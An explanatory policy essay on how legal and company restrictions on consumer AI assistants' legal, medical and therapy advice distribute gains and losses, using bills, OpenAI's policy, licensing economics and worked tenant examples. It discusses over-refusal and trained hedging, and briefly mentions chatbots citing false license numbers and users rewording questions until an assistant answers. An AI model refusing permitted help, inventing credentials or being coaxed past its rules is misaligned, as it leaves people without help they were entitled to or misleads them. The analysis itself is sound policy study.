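# Who Gains and Who Loses When Consumer AI Assistants Are Restricted From Giving Advice

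## What is restricted, by whom, and for which users

Consumer AI assistants are chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that answer the public's questions on nearly any subject. People bring them problems they might otherwise take to a lawyer, doctor or therapist, and lawmakers and AI companies have responded by limiting how the assistants may help. A restriction is any law, company rule, trained refusal or access limit that reduces what an assistant will do for its user. The distributive consequences of a restriction are how its gains and losses are divided among groups, above all between people who can pay a professional and people who cannot. Whether the gains exceed the losses in total is a separate question.

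A tenant in New York who has received an eviction notice and cannot afford a lawyer might ask a chatbot what to file. To answer fully, the chatbot would explain what kind of case the landlord has brought and how long the tenant has to respond. It would also ask about facts such as whether the rent is owed and whether the heat failed last winter, choose the defenses that fit those facts, and draft the court filing. Four kinds of restriction can keep the tenant from getting that answer.

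Licensing law reserves some of this help for lawyers and may make a company liable if its chatbot provides it. Company usage rules can forbid a use that no law forbids, and the company can close the account of anyone who breaks them. Trained refusals and hedges come from the developer, who trains the model to decline certain requests, or to answer in generalities and recommend an attorney. The tenant then sees a thin answer and can't tell what it left out. Over-refusal is when a model declines a request it could have answered safely, and researchers have tested whether this happens to some users more than others. Access limits depend on who is asking. Under tiered access, for example, a company gives approved users a stronger or less restricted model than it gives the public.

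These restrictions affect one another. A company that fears a lawsuit under a licensing law may add a usage rule, train its model to hedge, or keep a product out of one state. A bill can therefore change what the tenant reads before any court applies it.

### Legal information and legal advice

Every US state reserves the practice of law for licensed lawyers, though the rules vary. Giving reserved legal help without a license is called the unauthorized practice of law (UPL). In New York, Article 15 of the Judiciary Law prohibits practicing or appearing as an attorney without admission and registration. Two sections of the state's Education Law similarly restrict medicine, nursing, psychology and other professions, and make violations a crime.

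Courts and bar regulators have long tried to separate legal information, which anyone may give, from legal advice, which only a lawyer may give. Information states the law as it applies to everybody, for example that a tenant must respond by a certain date or that a landlord's failure to make repairs can be a defense. Advice applies the law to one person's facts and recommends a course of action, such as telling a tenant whose landlord left the boiler broken for two months to raise that defense and ask the judge to reduce what the tenant owes. A courthouse clerk can hand over a form but is not supposed to tell the tenant which boxes to tick.

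The distinction was easier to keep when unlicensed help came from a book. In *New York County Lawyers' Association v. Dacey* (1967), New York's highest court held that publishing a book of forms and instructions for avoiding probate was not the practice of law. A book gives every reader the same text, whereas a chatbot can ask the tenant questions and fit its answer to the replies. This tailoring accounts for much of the chatbot's value to the tenant, but it also makes the answer more like advice.

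### New York Senate Bill S7263

In April 2025, Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced a bill that would have applied the licensing rules directly to chatbots. The original version of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) would have prohibited the "proprietor" of a chatbot from letting it give "any substantive response, information, or advice" that would be a licensing crime or violate the ban on unlicensed law practice if a natural person gave it. The bill covered law and other professions, including medicine, psychology, engineering and architecture.

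The test is whether an unlicensed neighbor could lawfully give the tenant the same help as the chatbot. Nobody would call it practicing law if the neighbor told the tenant how many days there are to respond, so the chatbot may do the same. If the neighbor chose the defenses and drafted the court papers, a court could well call it UPL, and the proprietor of a chatbot that did this would be liable. The bill therefore did not ban legal information, despite its use of the word "information". Cases between these two are harder, such as a chatbot that is told about the boiler and replies that tenants in that position often raise a repair defense. In *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, the law firm Perkins Coie expected courts to find the line complex and heavily dependent on the facts, with only partial guidance from older cases about human helpers.

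The bill would also have created a private right of action, so an injured user could sue without waiting for a state agency. The user could have recovered actual damages, but attorneys' fees and costs only for a willful violation. A tenant who lost an apartment after a bad answer would have had a claim, though a lawyer has little reason to take a small case with no prospect of fees. Proprietors would have had to tell users that they were dealing with a chatbot, but that notice alone would not have protected them from liability.

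The provision that most directly affects people without lawyers is the definition of "proprietor." It covered any person, business, organization, institution or government entity that owns, operates or deploys a chatbot, but excluded third-party developers that only license their technology to a proprietor. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT itself, would have been a proprietor. But if a legal aid society or a court's help center licensed a model to offer tenants a free chatbot, the society or court would have been liable, and the model's developer would not. A large company can spread the cost of a lawsuit over millions of subscribers, but a legal aid society would have to weigh it against staff salaries and might reasonably decide not to build the chatbot.

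Gonzalez (2026) defended the bill on grounds of equal treatment in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, arguing that an unlicensed person who poses as a doctor and makes a patient sick faces criminal liability, so the company behind a chatbot that does the same should be held responsible too. The senator cited documented cases of chatbots giving users false medical license numbers, and of real harm from misinformation. The sponsors' memo, as Perkins Coie described it, also cited American Psychological Association warnings that chatbots "masquerading" as therapists, and built to reinforce users' existing beliefs, could lead vulnerable people to hurt themselves or others. Another argument for the bill is that chatbot errors can hurt poorer users more. A tenant who cannot afford a lawyer also cannot afford one to check the chatbot's work, so an error that a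 richer user would catch goes into the court file.

Critics mostly accepted the bill's aim but objected to its drafting. An article in Bloomberg Government, *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws*, pointed out that the bill's title referred to impersonation, but its operative text applied even if a chatbot never falsely claimed to have a license. Gonzalez had said that users would still get general information and advice as long as the chatbot did not present it as coming from a licensed professional, but the original text contained no such condition. The law firm Perkins Coie expected proprietors to respond to private lawsuits by filtering or abandoning legal and health chatbots, and thought the bill might do more to raise litigation risk than to curb unlicensed practice. Another firm, Dechert, judged that the bill could expose some companies to more liability than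 comparable measures in other states because it covered many professions and let private parties sue.

In the New York State Bar Association's *Memorandum in Support* (2026), the association's AI committee, which was not speaking for the whole association, endorsed the bill but objected to putting optometry, land surveying and interior design under the same rule as medicine and law. It feared uncertain enforcement and a chilling effect on legitimate uses. It wanted the legislature to consider each profession separately, starting where health, safety or constitutional rights are most at stake. Lawyers have an interest in keeping competitors out, so the committee's worry about overreach is more persuasive than its support for the bill.

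The sponsors rewrote the bill on May 26, 2026, and conceded the critics' main point. Under the New York State Senate's amended print, S7263-A, an operator (the new word for proprietor) may not knowingly permit a chatbot to impersonate a real or fictitious member of a covered profession in a way that would be unlawful for a person. The amendment replaces the private right of action with enforcement by the attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The definition of who is liable no longer mentions government entities, so a court's help center would probably not be liable, while a legal aid society would probably still count as an association or a firm. The amended bill keeps the disclaimer rule and adds a clause protecting the operator when a user deliberately gets around the operator's terms of service or safeguards to produce the impersonation.

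The original bill could have stopped a chatbot from drafting the tenant's court papers. The amended bill would have allowed this as long as the chatbot did not pose as a lawyer, although the older UPL rules would still have applied. A ban on fake credentials does almost no harm to honest users, rich or poor, because nobody benefits from believing a false license number. However, people often begin a request with "act as my lawyer" in the hope of a better answer, and a cautious operator might train its model to refuse all such requests. The amendment also took away users' right to seek damages under the bill, which Gonzalez had argued for in March on behalf of people harmed by a chatbot's false professional claims. By the end of May, only the state could bring a case under the bill.

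Neither version became law. LegiScan's bill history, *NY S07263*, shows that the Senate sent the amended bill to its Rules Committee on June 5, 2026, without voting on passage. Both chambers adjourned that day. Because 2026 was the second year of a two-year cycle, bills that had not passed both houses died and would need new numbers in the next session, according to the New York State Academy of Family Physicians' *2026 Health/Mental Hygiene End of Session Bill Summary* (2026). The Assembly had a companion bill with the same operative text, but it could not become law without the Senate.

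### Limits on AI therapy and on younger users

States that have restricted AI in a licensed field have tended to begin with mental health, as the bar committee recommended. In 2025, Illinois enacted HB 1806, which reserves therapy for licensed professionals and lets them use AI for tasks such as office administration. Nevada and Utah passed laws on AI and mental health the same year.

California came close to following with Senate Bill 903, by Senator Steve Padilla, which would have prohibited AI from providing or advertising "therapy" and set rules for therapists' own use of AI. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), the bill's sponsors were the state's psychological association, its association of marriage and family therapists, and a behavioral health association. Therapists know how bad therapy harms people, but they also compete with chatbots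 for clients, so their sponsorship is weak evidence that patients would have been better off.

Supporters' reasons for the bill also explain why it might have hurt some of the people it was meant to protect. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026) described users relying on "AI therapists" with no clinical oversight, in some cases with tragic outcomes, and attributed the growth of the practice partly to an overburdened mental health system. Nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few providers, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, in *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*. The shortage pushes people in distress toward unsupervised chatbots, but it also means that many who lost the chatbot would find no therapist to replace it. Judging the bill therefore depends largely on whether an unsupervised chatbot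 is better or worse for them than nothing, which the shortage alone does not settle.

LegiScan's *CA SB903* shows that California's Assembly passed SB 903 by 74 votes to 1 and the Senate approved the final text 40 to 0. The governor vetoed the bill on September 30, 2026, so Illinois residents live under a restriction that California residents do not, regardless of income.

New York enacted one restriction in 2026, and it applies by age. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law on October 28 that prohibits a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" when a chatbot designed for continuing personal conversation interacts with a child under 18. The attorney general can sue developers for damages or to have a chatbot shut down, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, as Levy (2026) reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. An age limit applies only to the group lawmakers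 mean to protect, whereas a limit on a subject such as legal advice applies to every user, and how much each user loses depends on what other help they can get.

### OpenAI's rule on tailored advice

A company rule can reach users in every state at once. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), effective October 29, forbid using its services to provide "tailored advice that requires a license," such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional has "appropriate involvement." That autumn, many people believed this was a sweeping new rule, and users on social media concluded that ChatGPT would no longer answer legal or medical questions.

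But Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of health AI, wrote that the clause was not a new change to the company's terms and that "model behavior remains unchanged," according to Tom's Guide in *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice*. The Decoder, in *ChatGPT’s behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same*, found no recent change to the handling of sensitive topics in the policy's changelog, and the October entry mentions only a single set of policies across OpenAI's products. A comparison of ChatGPT's replies before and after October 29 would be stronger evidence than the company's word, but OpenAI's later conduct also suggests that the policy did not change what ChatGPT answers. In January 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, which lets users upload medical records and connect fitness apps. More than 40 million people a day were already asking ChatGPT about their health, as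 Axios reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026).

Lawyers have read the clause mainly as protection for OpenAI. The law firm Baker Donelson told clients in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that people could still ask for legal, medical and financial advice, and that the revisions were essentially meant to limit liability for the output. In Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, the lawyer Brenda Leong put some of the responsibility on users, who should understand that the machine is "definitely not your lawyer." There is a fair case for this, since OpenAI cannot guarantee every answer from a general-purpose product, and users who know that will check the important ones. But the arrangement suits people who are able to check, and on this reading the tenant who uses a ChatGPT draft bears most of the risk.

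The clause may matter more to organizations that build on OpenAI's models than to people typing into ChatGPT. A nonprofit that ran a tenants' helpline on such a model would be giving others tailored advice, and it could lose access unless a lawyer took part. Free helplines are short of lawyers' time, and the policy does not specify how much involvement is "appropriate."

The episode also suggests that restrictions should not be judged by their wording. OpenAI's policy reads like a prohibition, but the company says it did not change the model's answers. A developer could retrain a model to hedge on eviction questions without changing its published rules. Finding out what answers users receive requires testing the models.

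### What decides who gains and who loses

Most of these rules let licensed professionals keep using AI. Gonzalez said that S7263 would not stop professionals from consulting it, Illinois lets therapists use it for office work, and OpenAI's clause permits tailored advice if a licensed professional is appropriately involved. A landlord with a lawyer can therefore benefit from AI through the lawyer, even if the tenant's chatbot refuses to help. The refusal does not necessarily hurt the tenant, because a confident but mistaken draft could be worse than no draft. Whether it does depends on several facts about the people affected.

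The first is need, meaning how many people face such a problem without professional help and what they stand to lose. The justice gap, the difference between the civil legal help people need and what they receive, is large, but a restriction matters only for the part an assistant could fill.

The effect of a restriction depends partly on what a person would do without the assistant's help. Someone with savings can hire a lawyer, so the restriction costs them the fee. A tenant facing eviction who can't afford a lawyer might find a legal aid office with room for another client, search the web, ask a cousin, or do nothing and lose both the case and their home by default.

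The harm rate, or the share of services that leave the consumer worse off, means little unless it is compared with what the consumer would otherwise have. If a chatbot seriously misled one tenant in twenty, it would do worse than a competent lawyer but possibly better than no help at all. Complaints and lawsuits measure harm only indirectly, and they leave out the losses that restrictions cause, because a tenant who acts on a wrong answer may eventually discover the error and complain, but one who got no answer will probably never learn that a good one was possible.

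Finally, people with money, credentials or know-how can avoid some restrictions. They can hire a professional who uses AI, qualify for a company's approved-user program, switch to a model with looser rules, or reword the question until the assistant answers it. If the people with the best alternatives to the assistant can also get around a restriction most easily, everyone else will bear most of its drawbacks and receive most of any protection it gives.

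## Economic theory of restricting advice

Economists worked out most of the arguments for and against restricting advice in studies of occupational licensing, long before chatbots existed. A licensing law bars people from a job, such as law or hairdressing, until they meet set requirements. It can protect customers from bad work, but it also tends to raise prices, and the customers it protects may not be the ones hurt by the higher prices.

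### Buyers who cannot judge quality

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Buyers of used cars cannot tell a good car from a lemon, so both sell at the same price, which reflects the average quality. Owners of good cars then keep them, the average quality falls, and buyers offer less.

In Akerlof's numerical example, the quality of cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2. A unit of quality is worth $1 to the current owners and $1.50 to the buyers, so every car should change hands. But at any price p up to $2, only owners whose cars are worth less than p will sell, so the average quality is p/2. A car of that quality is worth 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, to a buyer, which is less than the price, so no car sells at any price.

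Someone who buys a bad car finds out within months, but a client who loses in court may never know whether the lawyer was at fault. Economists call legal help a credence good because its quality is hard to judge even after purchase. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) note in *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* that clients rely on rough signs of quality, such as the prestige of a lawyer's law school. Chatbot users have fewer signs to rely on, because a wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one.

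Akerlof listed several institutions that reduce the problem. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, a brand name lets disappointed buyers avoid that brand next time, and a license shows that a doctor, lawyer or barber has reached a certain level of skill.

Leland's 1979 paper *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* examined when a minimum quality standard would improve such a market. The blog Healthcare Economist illustrates the model with doctors. Better doctors have better-paid alternatives, so they practice only if fees are high enough, but patients can't tell doctors apart and pay them all the same. A minimum standard removes the worst doctors, which raises average quality and therefore what patients are willing to pay, but it also leaves fewer doctors. In this version, a low standard is always better than none, but a high one can harm patients more through scarcity than it helps them through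 quality. Standards do the most good where buyers are sensitive to quality and keep buying when the price rises, and where quality is cheap to provide.

The result depends on the assumption about better-paid alternatives. In a Federal Trade Commission working paper, Metzger agreed that lemons markets are a general phenomenon but found that if suppliers' opportunity costs fall with quality instead of rising, licensing is not always desirable. AI companies may be closer to this case, because a company with a strong model has no better-paid line of work to move to, although it might reserve the model for business customers.

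Rules on the unauthorized practice of law also differ from the standard in Leland's model, which is a minimum level of quality that an accurate enough chatbot would meet. The rules depend on who gives the advice, so greater accuracy does not make a chatbot's advice lawful.

Leland added that a profession that sets its own standard will probably set it too high, since scarcity raises its members' incomes. Conversable Economist's *Occupational Licensing US and International* (2026) describes the supporters of licensing as a coalition of "Baptists and bootleggers." Baptists favored limits on alcohol on moral grounds, and bootleggers favored them because they made bootlegging more profitable. The figures it quotes from medicine fit this account. Between 1980 and 2025, the US population grew by 50 percent and the population over 64 by 140 percent, but first-year places in traditional US medical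 schools grew by only 34 percent. Applicants have outnumbered places by more than two to one every year since 2003.

Berk and van Binsbergen (2022) are more skeptical of standards than Leland. In their model, from *Regulation of Charlatans in High-Skill Professions*, a minimum standard drives out charlatans but leaves consumers worse off because the remaining professionals face less competition. Even telling consumers who is competent leaves them worse off in this model. Whether a standard helps consumers overall therefore depends on which model better describes the market, and theory alone cannot settle that for legal advice.

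### Buyers who would have chosen something cheaper

Average quality and price don't show which buyers gain and which lose. Shapiro (1986), in *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing*, treated a license as a requirement that every professional have a certain amount of training. Where customers can't check the work, training helps by making good service more likely. But Shapiro found that the gains tend to go to customers who value quality highly, while those who care less about it lose.

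Suppose a tenant could choose between a lightly trained adviser for $200 and a lawyer for $1,000 without licensing. A licensing law then bars the adviser from practicing. Tenants who wanted a well-trained professional can be surer of getting one, but those who would have hired the adviser must pay another $800 or go without help.

In Shapiro's model, licensing may still raise total gains if customers cannot observe how much training a professional has. If they can, licensing makes some people worse off and nobody better off, because those who want a well-trained professional could have chosen one anyway. Under certification, customers instead learn how much training professionals have but remain free to hire anyone. Certification also tends to favor those who value quality highly, and it can be worse for everyone than licensing or no rule at all if professionals get extra training just to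 stand out.

Economists measure how much people "value quality" by how much they will pay for it, which depends on how much money they have. A tenant with $300 in the bank may want a good lawyer as badly as the landlord does, but in the model this tenant is indistinguishable from someone who prefers cheap advice. In legal services, Shapiro's result is therefore partly about differences in wealth.

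### What licensing does to prices and quality

Most studies find that licensing raises prices, and fewer find that it raises quality. According to the libertarian magazine Reason, nine of the 11 studies of prices in a 2015 White House review found significantly higher prices where licensing was stricter, while 10 of the 12 studies of quality found no improvement.

In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, Kleiner and Soltas (2022) estimated who bears the cost of licensing, using occupations that some states license and others do not. Opticians, for example, need a license in Texas but not in Louisiana. Licensing raised wages by 15 percent and cut employment by 29 percent. Customers valued the licensed service more, but the extra value offset only 80 percent of the price increase. Licensing destroyed about 12 percent of the total value of trade in the occupation, and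 consumers bore 30 percent of that loss. Workers bore the rest, mainly because their higher pay did not cover the cost of the required training.

Kleiner and Soltas warn that their main findings are uninformative about lawyers and doctors, whom every state licenses. But they also observe that licensing adds more value in occupations that more states license. Extending that pattern to occupations licensed everywhere, they estimate that licensing raises customers' willingness to pay by half, enough to make it worthwhile. This is a long extrapolation, and willingness to pay gives more weight to the preferences of richer clients, but the estimate is a reason against using the study as evidence for abolishing lawyers' licenses.

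Studies of how licensing affects quality often rely on customers' ratings. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) used data from an online home improvement platform and found that stricter licensing was associated with less competition and higher prices, but not with more satisfied customers. *Occupational Licensing of Uber Drivers* (Hall, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) compared trips with licensed and unlicensed drivers and found no consistent benefit from licensing, in either passengers' ratings or measurements of their driving. But passengers can judge a ride far more easily than clients can judge whether a lawyer missed a defense.

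Childbirth in the early 20th century may be a closer comparison, because mistakes could kill and mothers could not easily judge a midwife's skill beforehand. The Institute for Justice campaigns against licensing, but its *Steep Consumer and Economic Costs With Limited Benefits* acknowledges evidence that licensing midwives reduced deaths of mothers and infants. It adds that restricting the supply of midwives reduces access to care. None of these studies compares a licensed professional with a machine that costs almost nothing to use.

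### The break-even harm rate

A small calculation shows what would have to be true for a particular user to be better off with the AI. Let p be the chance that the AI's help succeeds and B the benefit if it does. The cost of using the AI is c. Let h be the harm rate and L the size of the loss when bad advice does harm. In the remaining cases the advice neither helps nor hurts. On average, using the AI is then worth pB − c − hL. The outside option, whatever the user would do without the AI, is worth V. The AI is the better choice if pB − c − hL is greater than V, which is the same as saying that h is below

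h* = (pB − c − V) / L

This is the break-even harm rate. If the AI harms users more often than this, the user is better off without it.

This example uses invented figures for three tenants facing eviction. The AI is free and succeeds half the time (p = 0.5), and winning is worth $2,000, so the AI's help is worth $1,000 before counting any harm. Rosa has no other help and would win one time in five alone, so her V is $400. Paul can pay $1,000 for a lawyer who wins nine times in ten, which is worth $1,800, so his V is $800. Bad advice would cost either of them $3,000. Denise is in Rosa's position, except that bad advice could lead her to sign away a subsidized lease, which would cost her $9,000.

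| Invented tenant | Outside option (V) | Loss from bad advice (L) | Break-even harm rate (h*) | Average effect of using an AI that harms 10% of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa, no other help | $400 | $3,000 | 20% | $300 better off |
| Paul, has a lawyer | $800 | $3,000 | 6.7% | $100 worse off |
| Denise, no other help and more to lose | $400 | $9,000 | 6.7% | $300 worse off |

Rosa's alternative is so much worse than Paul's that she should accept an AI three times as dangerous as the one he should accept, which is the argument for access. Denise, like Rosa, is poor and has no lawyer, but her break-even rate is the same as Paul's. Poverty therefore strengthens both the case for access, because it worsens the alternatives, and the case for protection, because it can make a mistake more harmful.

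If the AI harms one user in ten, a ban costs Rosa $300 and saves Denise $300. The ban makes no difference to Paul as long as he knows which option is better, because he can ignore the AI and call the lawyer. A legislature or AI company that cannot tell Rosa from Denise has to hurt one of them to help the other.

The success rate matters as much as the harm rate. If the AI's advice succeeded only 30 percent of the time, Rosa's break-even rate would fall from 20 to 6.7 percent. If it succeeded 20 percent of the time, the same as she does alone, her break-even rate would be zero. Judging a restriction therefore requires trials that measure how well users do with the AI's help, as well as records of harm.

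Many restrictions make answers vaguer instead of removing them, which probably lowers both the AI's success rate and its harm rate. Suppose hedging cuts the success rate to 30 percent and the harm rate from 10 to 2 percent. Compared with having no AI, Rosa gains $140 instead of $300, and Denise gains $20 instead of losing $300. Hedging is a reasonable compromise on these figures, but if it cut the success rate to 20 percent, both women would be better off ignoring the AI.

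The formula gives a dollar the same weight for everyone, though a dollar usually matters more to a poorer person. When the AI is free, doubling the weight of every dollar leaves h* unchanged, because B, V and L all double. But losing a home can do lasting damage that a gain of the same dollar amount would not make up for, which lowers the harm rate a poor user should accept.

### When users misjudge the AI

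If Denise knew that the AI harmed one user in ten, she could decide not to use it and would not need a ban to protect her. The case for protecting users from their own choices depends on users misjudging such risks.

Amir, Chriki and Omer (2026), in *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, think this likely, because the people who use legal AI mostly have no lawyer and know little law. They give the example of Joe, whose airline cancels a $50 flight and won't refund it. A lawyer would cost $500, so the airline knows that Joe won't sue and can offer him very little. A $10 AI makes the threat of a lawsuit believable, even if its advice is mediocre. But courts have penalized people for filing AI-written papers that cite invented cases, and Joe may not know this. Suppose the AI gives Joe an even chance of winning, which makes the claim worth $15 on average after the AI's fee. If he also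 faces a 1 percent chance of a $2,000 penalty, he should drop the claim, because the penalty would cost him $20 on average.

Users can underestimate or overestimate the harm rate. If Denise believes it is 2 percent, she expects to gain $420 and uses an AI that costs her $300 on average. If Rosa has read about invented cases and believes the rate is 25 percent, she avoids an AI that would have helped her. A ban protects Denise from her mistake but does not help Rosa, who would still go without the AI.

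Providers' incentives make the problem worse. Amir and colleagues argue that when an AI serves most users well, its overall success hides the few it fails badly, and the company faces less pressure to fix or disclose the errors. Akerlof pointed out that a brand name lets customers punish bad quality, but they can do this only if they find out about it.

### When the AI replaces a better option

Some people who would have hired a lawyer will use a free chatbot instead. Bibas, who favors loosening the rules, wrote in a Yale Law Journal Forum essay that it is hard to help people who cannot afford legal services without also attracting people who struggle to pay for them and would much rather pay less. Paul may be one of them. If he underestimates the AI's harm rate and drops the lawyer, he loses $100 on average.

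Even so, if every user were like either Rosa or Paul, allowing the AI would do more good than harm as long as fewer than three quarters of them had given up a lawyer for it, because Rosa gains three times as much as Paul loses. But if many users were like Denise, allowing it could do more harm than good even if nobody gave up a lawyer.

The AI may also change the value of the alternatives. If competition from chatbots led Paul's lawyer to cut the fee from $1,000 to $800, Paul would gain $200 without using a chatbot. AI can also make lawyers cheaper without giving any advice. Lawyers in a 2017 survey cited by Curl and colleagues did 2.3 hours of billable work in an average eight-hour day and collected payment for only 1.6. Software that finds clients and follows up on unpaid invoices could raise both figures, and UPL rules do not prohibit it. But if low-fee lawyers lost enough clients to close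 their offices, tenants who needed someone to represent them in court would be worse off.

### Costs to other people

The break-even rate includes only effects on the user. Kleiner and Soltas also leave effects on other people out of their model, but mention them as a possible reason to license some occupations. For example, a careless builder can injure a passerby who had no say in the hiring. An AI that helps people sue will help some of them bring bad cases, which cost their opponents money and take up judges' time. It can also help a swindler write a convincing legal threat.

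Suppose each use of the AI costs other people $300 on average. Rosa's own break-even rate is still 20 percent, but the break-even rate falls to 10 percent when everyone's costs are included. A restriction could then make sense even if Rosa understood the AI perfectly.

However, not every loss an opponent suffers should count. If Rosa's landlord is demanding rent she doesn't owe, the landlord loses nothing they had a right to when she wins. When a defendant loses to a bad claim because they lacked advice, that mistake is a harm of restricting advice. A ban also targets swindlers poorly, because they can switch to another model more easily than most tenants can.

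### When both sides have AI

Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI should not be expected to make legal results cheaper by default, and one reason is that the other side, such as Rosa's landlord, can use it too. They distinguish what lawyers produce, such as motions and contracts, from what clients want, such as keeping an apartment. Because the result of a lawsuit often depends on which side makes the stronger case in writing, both sides may use AI to produce more documents without either gaining an advantage.

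Their main example is discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Computer searches could have made this cheaper, but lawyers used the growing number of digital files to demand more from their opponents or to bury them in irrelevant material. Among large companies, average spending on major lawsuits rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. These figures do not isolate the effect of digitization, and Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on discovery is limited.

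The argument is strongest when both sides already have lawyers, and in cases involving poor people they often don't. Debt collection suits in the United States grew from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013, partly because technology let collectors buy debts and file suits cheaply. More than 70 percent of defendants lose by default because they never respond, although many of the suits have no merit. New York has a check-box form for responding, but defendants filling it out must decide whether to invoke "laches," the defense that a plaintiff waited too long to sue. A chatbot that explained the word could help a defendant contest a case that would otherwise end in default. Because the plaintiffs already have technology that helps them sue, advice for defendants would reduce the imbalance.

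An arms race does not by itself justify a restriction, as the tenants' figures show. Suppose the landlord's lawyer starts using AI, and Rosa's chance of winning drops by ten percentage points whether or not she uses it herself. Her outside option is now worth $200 instead of $400, and the AI's help is worth $800 instead of $1,000. She is worse off than if the landlord had no AI, but her break-even rate is still 20 percent. Most restrictions on consumer assistants leave lawyers free to use AI, so Rosa would lose the AI's help while the landlord kept it. But if the two AIs largely cancelled each other out and hers raised her chance of winning only from 10 to 25 percent, her break-even rate would fall to 10 percent, and the court time both sides used would be a stronger reason not to allow it.

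Court capacity is another limit. Curl and colleagues cite a rough estimate by the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel that AI could increase litigation two- to fivefold. Judges might respond by taking longer, handing cases to assistants or making it harder to sue, and some of these responses would hurt poorer litigants. Abramowicz (2026) is more hopeful about costs, provided that procedure adapts. For example, if legal work became cheaper, courts that openly weighed the costs and benefits of a trial could let more cases go to a verdict. These concerns don't apply to a simple will, which has no opponent and seldom needs a judge.

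### Who pays under a ban and its alternatives

A ban costs people like Rosa money in cases they could have won with the AI's advice. Some of what users lose goes to lawyers, as fees from clients who would otherwise have used the AI.

Requiring a lawyer to review the AI's work, as OpenAI's clause on tailored advice seems to provide for, spreads the cost over all users. If the user pays $150 for a review, Rosa benefits only if it cuts the harm rate by more than five percentage points. For Denise, a cut of just under two points is enough. Amir and colleagues object that review costs too much to reach most people who need help, and that reviewers with too many cases may stop reading carefully.

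Disclosure costs the provider little, but the user still bears any loss from wrong advice. Texas exempts technology products from its law on the unauthorized practice of law if they adequately disclose that they are no substitute for a licensed lawyer (Markovich and Ebron, 2025, *Scaling Justice*). Rosa and Denise cannot learn from such a notice how often the AI is wrong. If it gave error rates for each kind of problem, and users understood them, Rosa could use the AI and Denise could avoid it, which would be a better result than under either a ban or no rule. Someone would first have to measure those rates.

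Liability, like Akerlof's guarantee, is meant to make the provider pay. Markovich and Ebron argue that product liability and consumer protection laws already give people harmed by legal AI a remedy. Both have an interest in avoiding new rules, since Markovich heads a trade association for companies that sell such tools and Ebron runs one of the companies, Courtroom5. Amir and colleagues doubt the existing remedies. Many providers disclaim liability in their terms of service, and the paper cites Courtroom5's as an example. A user must also prove that the AI's error caused the loss, and a young company may not have enough money to compensate everyone its product has harmed. Above all, suing takes the legal help that the user could not afford in the first place. The original S7263 had the same weakness, since it let users recover attorneys' fees only for willful violations. Unless suing becomes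 easier, users will bear most of the loss. But making it easier will lead some providers to raise prices or withdraw, which may affect their users much like a ban.

Amir and colleagues propose liability insurance, which the law could make compulsory. In their example, an AI's mistake gets a $5,000 small claim dismissed. The user receives the full $5,000 without going to court, and the provider pays a $1,000 deductible. Providers with more errors would also pay higher premiums, giving them a reason to improve. Insurers have little experience with such risks, so coverage would begin with errors that are easy to identify, such as missed deadlines. Bad strategic advice would be much harder to cover, because an insurer would still have to decide whether the AI or a weak case caused a tenant to lose.

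Insurance spreads losses among users. In the tenants' example, suppose half the users are like Rosa, half are like Denise, and the AI harms one in ten. Claims average $600 per user. If the provider charges every user this amount as a flat fee, both women are left with $400 on average, the same as without the AI, and any overhead makes it not worth using. But if the threat of higher premiums led the provider to halve the harm rate, the fee would fall to $300 and each woman would be $300 better off than without the AI.

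A legal aid society that offered the chatbot free to 10,000 such tenants would then owe $3 million in premiums. If it could not raise the money from donors or the state, it would have to charge the tenants, and some would not have $300 to spare before the hearing.

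## Surveys of unmet need and of who turns to AI

Whether an AI assistant would help someone like Rosa depends partly on what she would do without it, and the main evidence on that comes from legal needs surveys. Researchers ask people about ordinary situations in which civil law affects the outcome, such as falling behind on the rent or disputing a bill, rather than asking whether they have had a legal problem, because many would not recognize one. Anyone who reports a situation then says how badly it affected them, what they did about it and whom they asked for help.

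Researchers have carried out more than 250 legal needs surveys in 110 countries and jurisdictions over 30 years, according to the American Bar Foundation's *State of the Art in Civil Legal Needs Surveys* (2025). The foundation distinguishes a justiciable event, which is any experience that the law regulates or could help resolve, from a legal need, which takes legal expertise to resolve. A boiler that the landlord won't fix is a justiciable event even if the tenant thinks it's just bad luck. It becomes a legal need only if getting it fixed takes legal knowledge, whether that comes from the tenant, a cousin or a lawyer. Estimates of unmet need often treat the two as the same.

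The number of problems a survey finds also depends on how it asks. A 1994 American Bar Association survey asked low- and moderate-income households about 67 circumstances over one year, and about half reported at least one. *Accessing Justice in the Contemporary USA* (Sandefur 2014) asked individual adults in a Midwestern city about 98 situations over 18 months, and 66 percent reported at least one. A higher count in a later survey may therefore reflect a longer list or a longer period rather than more problems.

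### The Justice Gap study

The most quoted American figures come from the Legal Services Corporation (LSC), the country's largest funder of civil legal aid. For its latest study, NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, questioned a nationally representative sample between October and December 2021, including 2,003 adults with household incomes at or below 125 percent of the federal poverty level and 3,305 with higher incomes. The LSC's *Introduction* (2022) to the study reports that 74 percent of the low-income households had at least one civil legal problem in the past year. Among low-income adults, 38 percent had personally had a problem that affected them "very much" or "severely." They received no legal help, or not enough, for 92 percent of these problems.

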